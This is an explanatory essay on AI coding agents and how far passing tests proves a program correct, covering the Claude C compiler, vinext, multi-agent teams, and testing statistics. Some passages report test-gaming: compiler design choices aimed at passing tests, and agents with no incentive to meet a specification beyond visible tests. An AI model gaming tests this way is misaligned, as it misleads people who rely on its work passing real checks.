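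The compiler also had serious limits. Its code ran more slowly than code GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Linux also needs some 16-bit code to start up on ordinary PC processors. The compiler's version of this code was over 60 kilobytes, well above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it called GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing features. By then the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

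Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares it to a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and sees nothing new in its design. He also thinks that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, where a human programmer would have looked for a general solution. He therefore expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suites, and took the bugs that users had reported as confirmation.

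Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, provides a way to check this. Regehr's research group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to test whether compilers translate them correctly. In an early trial, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Those error rates are dreadful for a compiler, and they fit Lattner's view.

But the errors were easy to fix. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines of C and gave it to another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, along with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each tool. Regehr points out that a compiler built against one set of tests could have been too specialized to repair. Building against tests had left mistakes in this one but hadn't ruined its design, at least for the part of C that the two tools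 cover. Regehr expects more bugs outside that part, and doesn't consider the compiler even a useful prototype by professional standards.

### A web framework and a database

Cloudflare, a company that runs websites for others, tried something similar in the same month. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted a version that ran more easily on its own servers. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how one engineering manager and Claude produced a replacement called vinext in more than 800 sessions, which cost about $1,100 in total.

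Next.js came with thousands of tests, and Faulkner copied many of them. For each small task, the AI wrote code and tests, and Faulkner merged the code if everything passed. If not, the AI saw the error messages and tried again. Within a week vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js interface, and one outside customer was already using it on a live site. Faulkner had to redirect the AI regularly, and writes that the project wouldn't have worked nearly as well if it had lacked the thorough documentation, the test suite, a good existing build tool or a capable model. The project needed far fewer attempts than AlphaCode did, but it still needed tests that somebody else had written, which supports Davis's second objection four years later and with far better models.

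Outsiders soon found holes that those tests hadn't covered. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 problems that the security company's automated scanner found and a person then confirmed. Hacktron sells this kind of scanning, but it published working demonstrations of the worst problems, and the developers fixed them. Three are especially relevant here:

- **Mixed-up users:** vinext could give one visitor another visitor's login session if their requests arrived at about the same time. The tests sent only one request at a time, so they could never have caught this.
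- **A way around the login page:** vinext decoded web addresses twice, and checked whether a page required a login in between. Someone who wrote "admin" with one letter encoded twice could get past the check, because the check saw a half-decoded word that didn't match. Hacktron says that the code at each stage was correct, but the stages disagreed about what the address was.
- **A missing unwritten rule:** Next.js avoids sharing stored responses between users when a request contains login details. According to Hacktron, neither the documentation nor the tests mention this rule, so vinext didn't follow it and could serve one user's profile to everyone.

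In the login problem, as in the one with the dates, the parts work separately but fail together. Like Hacktron, the security team at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, found such flaws. It reported seven vulnerabilities within days, two of them critical, according to PentesterLab (2026). Cloudflare's staff said in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that the agents had repeated security mistakes the original programmers of Next.js once made.

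*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had its agents rebuild the widely used database SQLite in Rust from only its documentation. Cursor withheld a suite of database tests from the agents and used it to measure the result. With the model Grok 4.5, the agents passed 80 percent of the suite in four hours. An older version of the system, using the same model, had such serious problems that Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

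Cursor's system, unlike Carlini's, has a hierarchy. Planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces until worker agents can do each one. Planners never write code and workers never plan, so neither has to keep track of the whole project. Lin thinks this explains more of the system's success than working in parallel does. But the hierarchy has its own interaction problem, because two planners that don't know about each other may build the same thing in incompatible ways.

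Some programs are harder to divide into parts. Lin says that a web browser Cursor's agents built earlier in the year worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, reports that Claude had been writing another browser from scratch for seven weeks, as a test of how an autonomous system handles a large project, and that the browser could display a post on the social network X.

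### Do agents do better when they share their progress?

The agents in these projects built on one another's work, whereas AlphaCode relied on independent attempts. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave several copies of a model the same task and a shared folder for posting results, failures and useful files. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. The researchers compared the success rate of a team of k such agents, which they call team@k, with that of k independent agents.

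The researchers' main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so the researchers used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaves room for improvement.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved by a team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
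| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

A team of three therefore did about as well as four times as many independent agents, and a team of five did as well as between six and seven times as many. The gain came from only a few of the 25 games, since most were too hard for this model whether it worked in teams or independently. On one game, all 64 independent attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time.

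Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has m stages, and a test shows when an agent has completed each one. An independent agent has to get through all the stages itself, so the time until the first of them finishes is

T_best = the minimum, over agents, of (the sum of that agent's times for all m stages)

In a team, everyone moves on as soon as anyone completes a stage, so the time is

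T_team = the sum, over stages, of (the fastest agent's time for that stage)

If agents share each stage as soon as one of them completes it, the team can never take longer than the fastest of them would take alone. For example, suppose there are ten stages, each takes an agent one hour on average, and an agent is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long it has been trying. One agent needs 10 hours on average. The fastest of five independent agents needs about 6.6 hours, because an agent rarely gets through all ten stages quickly. A team of five needs 2 hours. With a limit of four hours, the team finishes 99.5 percent of the time, while at least one of the five independent agents finishes only 4 percent of the time.

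This is cumulative selection again, with several agents looking for the next improvement at once. The model assumes that sharing progress takes no time or effort and that agents continue to search independently afterwards. Park and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not a description of real agents. For example, if all five agents pursued the same two ideas, they would search no faster than two agents, and the average time would rise from 2 hours to 5.

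Something like this relay happened when the researchers asked agents to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best team's run, one agent suggested placing each shape where it would touch the most others, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion and, without looking at the first agent's code, wrote a version fast enough to try every rotation of each shape. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The result filled 94.5 percent of the space on average. The best of 60 agents working alone for the same three hours reached 88.3 percent, and the best published result was 89.4 percent.

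Sharing doesn't always help. Teams did worse than independent agents when each agent had produced fewer than about 400,000 tokens, because they spent so much effort on coordination. In another test, on two of the games, a team of five agents had to split the number of moves normally allowed to one agent, and it did worse than a single agent with the same total.

Teams also did no better than independent agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A single agent solved 52.5 percent of the tasks. At least one of two independent agents solved 62.4 percent, and teams of two solved 60.7 percent. The researchers ran only a few trials, so the small gap between the last two could be chance. They suggest that teams did no better because the official tests run only at the end, and the checks available along the way often cover just part of the task. In the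 model, a task with no reliable test before the end has only one stage, so m = 1 and the two formulas give the same answer.

### How far can larger teams go?

Although five agents can match 33, Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that even a thousand would be limited in what they could do. On Naam's reading of the experiments so far, more agents mostly add speed. They help much less with problems too hard for one agent, and those gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing up problems could change this conclusion.

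Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarizes the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimates of how efficiently agents work in parallel. A team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to get the same result, but could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as letting a single agent use three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held, 100 agents would achieve as much as one agent using 9 to 25 times as many tokens, and 1,000 agents as much as one using 27 to 125 times as many.

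These figures look much less favorable to teams than those of Park and colleagues, but the baseline is different. Ord compares a team with one agent that keeps working for longer, and so can build on its own progress. Park and colleagues get multiples of four and more by comparing teams with independent agents that each start from nothing, which are much easier to outperform on tasks with many stages.

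Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves on two games, and it did worse than a team of five. On one of them, the game that all 64 independent attempts had failed, the single agent passed each of the later levels at most 10 percent of the time. This counts against the view that teams are only faster. But the researchers tested only two games, chosen because teams did well on them, and they say that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

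Wang and colleagues tested much larger teams on four of their long tasks. Scores rose at first as they added agents, but fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. A single team of any size gives only one result to choose from. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which large groups of both people and models tended to settle on one solution and stop exploring.

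Wang and colleagues' teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work, though Cursor's experience with planners would suggest the opposite. This may be because the tasks differ. A database has many parts that different workers can build, but most of Wang and colleagues' tasks involve repeatedly improving one piece of code or one solution, so a manager has little to divide.

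## How much does passing a test suite prove about a program picked from many?

Candidate A, the program that drops the number 1 from a list, passed all three of its tests. How much this proves depends on the number of tests and the number of candidates tested. Probability theory can quantify the effect of both if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use.

### One program

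Let ε be the share of inputs on which a program gives a wrong answer. The program passes one random test with probability 1 − ε, so it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − ε)^n

A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs passes 10 tests 90 percent of the time, 100 tests 37 percent of the time and 300 tests 5 percent of the time.

Testers have the reverse problem. They know that the program passed n tests and want to know how large ε could be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which n straight passes would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − ε)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) ≈ −3. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

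ε ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 passes, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same formula to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication still can't rule out a risk of nearly 1 in 100.

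The shortcut works only with more than about 30 tests. For candidate A's three tests, the exact formula gives a limit of 63 percent, so even if the tests had been random, the program could have been wrong more than half the time.

More tests lower the limit but never bring it to zero. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that testers can try them all, such as a function whose only input is a single byte, which has 256 possible values.

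### The best of a thousand

The 95 percent describes how well the tests catch bad programs. It does not mean that a program that passed has a 95 percent chance of being good. A program with a 1 percent failure rate has about one chance in 20 of passing 300 tests, so if a thousand such programs take the tests, about 49 of them pass. In general, if N bad candidates are each wrong on at least a share ε of inputs, the expected number that pass is at most

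N(1 − ε)^n

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 candidates are correct and the other 990 are wrong on 1 percent of inputs. About 59 will pass, and only one in six of those will be correct. Making more candidates of the same quality doesn't improve that ratio if the tests stay the same.

The formula for the expected number holds even if the candidates share mistakes, as programs from the same language model often do. If all 1,000 candidates have the same bug, they all pass about 5 percent of the time and all fail otherwise. The average number that pass is still 49, but a tester who sees all 1,000 pass might wrongly take their agreement as strong evidence that they are correct.

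The tester can make a false positive unlikely by adding tests until the expected number of bad candidates that pass falls below 0.05. The chance that at least one passes is then also below 5 percent. The table shows roughly how many tests this takes. The last column counts all 10^791 possible texts of 400 characters as candidates.

| Share of inputs a bad program gets wrong | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates | Every 400-character text |
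|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 94 | 160 | 17,300 |
| 1% | 298 | 985 | 1,670 | 182,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,990 | 9,900 | 16,800 | 1.8 million |

Testing a million candidates instead of one increases the number of tests needed by a factor of less than six. Fifteen tests are enough to remove a thousand candidates that are each wrong half the time. The bad programs that pass a long test suite are therefore mostly ones that rarely fail, which are the hardest to tell from a correct program.

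### Why the number of tests grows so slowly

Each test removes a fixed fraction of the remaining bad candidates, so their number shrinks exponentially. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 69 tests halve it and 229 tests divide it by ten. Someone who generates ten times as many candidates therefore needs only 229 more tests. For small ε, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ (3 + ln N)/ε

The 3 comes from the rule of three. The ln N is added to account for choosing among the candidates, and it is the natural logarithm of their number.

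This is a standard result in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule that fits some examples will predict new ones. *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) traces the formula to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) connected it with the old advice to prefer simple explanations, which is why it is known as the Occam bound. There are few short rules, so a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck.

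Programs are rules of this kind, and the last column of the table applies the bound to them. With 182,000 random tests, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every 400-character program that passes them all is right on more than 99 percent of inputs, even if the machines generated every possible text. Each extra character adds about 450 tests. Random generation fails because it almost never produces a correct program, rather than because it produces too many wrong ones to filter.

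A long program doesn't necessarily need more tests than a short one. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the proof depends on how many rules the search could have chosen from, not on how simple they are. The same guarantee holds for Shalizi's example of a small set of rules that are nearly all enormously complicated. A thousand candidates of 10,000 lines each therefore need no more tests than a thousand candidates of ten lines, if both sets were complete before anyone drew the tests.

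### Where the assumptions fail

These results assume that:

- the tests are a random sample of real use;
- the builder made the candidates without seeing the tests;
- the oracle is always right;
- failures are spread widely enough over the inputs for a sample to find them.

Test inputs often differ from those in real use, so a program that passes its tests can still fail often. Suppose a tester checks candidate A on random lists of five whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The program fails whenever the list contains a 1, and only then. This happens in 0.25 percent of such lists, so the program has a 47 percent chance of passing 300 tests. A user then gives it lists of five ratings from 1 to 10. If all ratings are equally common, the program fails on 41 percent of those lists.

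Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Attackers make this problem worse because they look for inputs that make the program fail. The doubly encoded web address that got past vinext's login check would almost never occur in a random sample of ordinary requests.

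If the builder has seen the tests, a program can pass by storing the answers, however large its ε. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that far more programs pass a given set of visible tests than meet the specification. A coding agent that may stop once the tests pass, they add, has no incentive to distinguish programs that meet the specification from those that only pass the tests. They measure the resulting error as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

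Counting candidates no longer helps in this case, because the builder can use the tests to choose among all the programs it could have written. The Occam bound still applies if N includes all of those programs. A 400-character program is too short to store the answers to 182,000 tests. But a 100,000-line compiler, at 35 characters per line, would need about 1.6 billion random tests for the same guarantee. Keeping some tests hidden until the program is finished is usually much less work.

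The same difficulty arises when a builder repairs a program after it fails a test. The repaired program is a new candidate, made with knowledge of that test, and the repair may have introduced a new mistake. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that gaining confidence in a repair seems to require running the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

Mistakes in the oracle also do more damage as the number of tests grows. If 1 percent of the stored answers are wrong, a correct program passes 300 tests only 5 percent of the time and 985 tests about once in 20,000 tries. Adding tests to remove bad candidates would then remove good ones too. Sakakibara notes in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the original Occam results depend heavily on error-free examples. An oracle based on a misreading of the specification rejects correct programs and also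 accepts those that share the misreading.

Finally, a failure can matter even if it is too rare for the tests to find. Engineers can often assume that a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that works for 8 and 10 may fail for 9. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would probably never cause an error in a single copy, but among 5,000 copies running all the time, it would cause one about once a year.

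### How long would it take to test an aircraft's software?

Some software has to fail far less often than once in a thousand or a million uses. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. It formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software shouldn't be exempt.

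By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a program fails at most once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. If the program is one of 1,000 candidates, each candidate that hasn't failed needs about 1.1 million years of testing to keep the expected number of bad programs that pass below 0.05.

Running many copies of a program at once shortens the wait for a first failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a stricter requirement, a 10^−9 chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for a first failure is 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say the cost of such systems rarely allows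 more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer can be that confident sooner only by starting with strong evidence from another source.

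A method's good record with earlier programs is only weak evidence that its next program will be reliable. If it has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next program still has an 8 percent chance of falling short.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the long wait either, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing took 22 times as long as the estimated average time between failures when that average reached 289 time units, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for a small experimental program and estimated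 that the last bug they would need to remove would take 340,000 years to find.

Another idea is to run several programs and take the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so people working separately tend to get the same ones wrong. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is that reliable.

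These limits apply to time in service, but a computer can sometimes test a program much faster than anyone would use it. In Butler and Finelli's example, where each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years because it handles few inputs during a flight. They add that real aircraft controls receive about ten inputs a second or more, and that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

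A small function with a fast and reliable oracle is a much better case. If a machine can run and check a million random inputs per second, it can run three billion tests in 50 minutes, enough to show that the function fails on fewer than about one input in a billion. Showing the same for a function picked from a million candidates takes less than five hours. Most bad candidates would fail long before that, so the machine would spend little time on them.

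Some large systems are very reliable, but their users usually discover this after release. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, even though the standard acknowledges that this method can hardly ever demonstrate such high reliability in advance.

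### Why code coverage doesn't solve the problem

Programmers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to measure and doesn't require random tests, but a test can execute a faulty line without revealing the fault. Given the list [3, −1, 2], candidate A runs its only line of code, keeping some numbers and dropping another. The test therefore achieves 100 percent coverage, but it doesn't reveal that candidate A is wrong, because the output for this list is correct.

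Coverage also can't reveal code the builder forgot to write. When vinext left out the unwritten rule about requests containing login details, a coverage tool had no line to mark as untested.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines by choosing at random from the developers' own tests. They then made many small changes to the programs, such as altering a constant or reversing a condition, and counted how many each suite detected.

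Suites with higher coverage found more of these faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection weakened, by an amount that varied greatly between programs. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage.

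Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative. Counting branches, or combinations of conditions within a branch, ranked the suites in nearly the same order as counting lines. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore question an aviation standard that requires a strict form of coverage for the most critical software, because the requirement may add cost without improving quality. However, few of their suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage was related to effectiveness only at very high levels.

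They still recommend coverage for finding parts of a program that need more tests. The developers' full suite for one of the five programs ran only 27 percent of its lines, so it couldn't detect a mistake in the other 73 percent.

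## Can more attempts make up for weak tests?

Generating more programs makes it more likely that at least one will pass a weak test suite, but the chance that a passing program is correct stays the same however many programs the builder generates.

### The ceiling

As before, p is the chance that one candidate is correct. Let f be the chance that a wrong candidate passes the tests. Assume for now that correct candidates always pass. Then a candidate is correct and passes with probability p, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of passing programs that are correct is

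p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With f = 0.05 and p = 0.5, about 95 percent of the passing programs are correct. With the same tests and p = 0.01, only about 17 percent are correct, as in the earlier example with 10 correct programs among 1,000 candidates.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of getting a correct program after N attempts. It equals the ceiling above times the chance that at least one program passes, 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single program passes. The table gives the results for p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, for a builder who submits the first program that passes.

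| Attempts | At least one candidate is correct | Builder submits a correct program | Builder submits a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 83% | almost never |

Solve coverage rises to nearly 100 percent, but the builder's success rate stops rising at 17 percent. Picking at random from all the passing programs, instead of taking the first, gives the same result.

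More attempts help with false negatives. If the tests reject half of all correct programs, the builder can compensate by trying about twice as many programs. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches a language model had scored. When the agent had one attempt per GitHub issue, submitting only patches that scored above 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the filter rejected correct patches and there were no others to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was the better choice.

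### Can a weak model catch up with GPT-4o?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying again until a program passes the tests. The study filtered programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python tasks. It then judged which passing programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks.

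They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task from each model. They collected 1,000 per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed. The other models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and older models such as Vicuna 7B.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Several models were less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. This happens whenever the strong model's first attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's program that has passed the tests. For example, if wrong programs pass a quarter of the time, each of a model's attempts at a problem needs at least a 69 percent chance of being correct for its passing programs to match a rival that gets the problem right 90 percent of the time.

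Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks the researchers analyzed, fewer than 90 percent of the passing programs were correct. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that picks the right numbers but converts each to a whole number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

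### Why do false positives become more common with more attempts?

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts. The attempts are independent and the model gets no worse, but the mix of problems changes. The model solves most of the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where p is lower and a larger share of passing programs are wrong.

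The researchers illustrate this with a model that has only two levels of difficulty, using values from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. Easy problems make up 58 percent of the total, and each attempt at one is correct 87 percent of the time. Hard problems make up the other 42 percent, and each attempt at one is correct 13 percent of the time. A wrong program passes the tests a quarter of the time. The table is calculated from these values.

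| Attempt | Share of the remaining problems that are hard | Chance that a program passing on this attempt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

More attempts don't change the ceiling for each kind of problem, which is 96 percent for easy problems and 37 percent for hard ones. With one attempt at each of 100 problems, the builder gets about 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones, and has nothing to submit for the other 33 problems. With unlimited attempts, it gets 72 correct programs and 28 wrong ones, so the extra attempts add 16 correct programs and 17 wrong ones.

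### When is another attempt worth making?

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and accepting a wrong one costs c. If a passing program is correct with probability q, accepting it is worth q − (1 − q)c on average. This is positive only when

q > c / (1 + c)

If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, accepting a program is worthwhile only if q is above 80 percent. In the two-level model, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time, so one attempt is worthwhile. A program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58 percent of the time, so the builder should stop after the first even if nothing has passed. If the harm only equals the benefit, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit,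 the builder is better off not trying.

Stroebl and colleagues repeated this calculation with real programs. For four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, they took 200 programs per HumanEval task and tried them in random order until one passed or they reached a set number of attempts. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the payoff for each limit. At a cost-benefit ratio of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation did not penalize additional attempts.

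At low ratios, the best limit on attempts varied much more between models. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also had no data on the ratios in real projects. A bug in a throwaway script may do almost no harm, while one in a login system can do harm that far exceeds the program's value.

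### Can better tests raise the ceiling?

The ceiling applies only while the tests and the model stay the same, and the builder can change both. Better tests lower f, and halving f doubles the odds that a passing program is correct, because those odds equal the odds that an untested candidate is correct, divided by f.

For a problem with p = 0.01, raising the ceiling to 95 percent requires cutting f from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,900. This can take relatively few extra tests. If every wrong program fails on 1 percent of inputs, it takes about 750 random tests instead of 298, or about 2.5 times as many. But checks often overlap or miss the same mistakes, and then f falls more slowly. *NOVA* (2026) uses a simple model in which f falls as a power of the effort spent on checking each candidate. In that model, if doubling the effort halves f, the same improvement takes 94 times as much effort.

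With a strict enough filter, extra attempts keep helping for longer. Iyengar proves that with N attempts, the success rate is at most N × f lower than it would be with a filter that never accepts a wrong program. If f is 0.001, the loss with ten attempts is therefore at most one percentage point. In Iyengar's tests on CodeContests problems, the example tests rarely accepted wrong programs, and making 64 times as many attempts increased the share of problems solved from 2.9 to 15.3 percent.

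The kind of test also matters. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, used model-written tests to choose which programs to train a small model on. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The extra tests mostly removed programs for harder problems, partly because some of the tests were faulty. Replacing the basic tests with ones aimed at unusual inputs and untested logic also raised accuracy by 3 points. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the trained model's accuracy, not how many wrong programs passed the tests.

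Builders can also check each candidate more thoroughly as they generate more. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving on reasoning problems as it generated more answers and checked them itself, and that it overtook OpenAI's o1-preview on popular benchmarks. This is consistent with the ceiling, because the filter improved along with the number of attempts.

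### Do stronger models solve the problem?

A stronger model has a higher p, which raises the ceiling, but its wrong programs also pass the tests more often. Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues had collected and found that 1.5 percent of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs tend to be nearly right, so a short test suite misses the error.

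This result is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because the two measure different things. Iyengar's figure is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, and a weak one has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. About 97 percent of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88 percent of the weak model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that it still does better.

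The stronger model does lose some of its advantage, though, because its mistakes are harder to catch. If they were as easy to catch as the weak model's, 99.8 percent of its passing programs would be correct. A builder who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume the tests are as strict as before and has to measure f again.

Another way to raise p is to start from a program that is almost correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 bug fixes that had passed a set of tests and found that four, or 1.85 percent, were wrong. For programs written from scratch, it reports a rate of 6.5 percent in a sample of 101.

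### Does ranking the programs that pass help?

A pass-or-fail test doesn't rank the programs that pass, even when other evidence suggests which is best. In Iyengar's comparison on GitHub issues, submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than using any of the pass marks tried, as long as the agent had made at least two attempts.

Ranking answers by score can also work less well than filtering them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43 percent of the time, while filtering the answers with a single yes-or-no verdict from a language model gave 46 to 49 percent. With many candidates, the result of ranking depends on how often the highest-scoring ones are correct, and a scoring method that is good on average can still be unreliable for those candidates.

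*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) proves that picking the best-scoring answer and resampling until one clears a pass mark reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation, so the accuracy of ranking is limited too. It also shows that accuracy after many attempts generally can't be predicted from results after a few. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested two small models on math problems and found that guiding the search with an imperfect scorer helped at first but eventually did worse than plain repeated sampling.

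### What do newer models show?

Stroebl and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder models, also from 2024, and found a more encouraging result. They gave small models eight attempts and a large model one. From the programs that passed the visible tests, they submitted the one to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, then judged it on hidden tests. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

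| Benchmark | 3B model, 8 attempts | 7B model, 8 attempts | 32B model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

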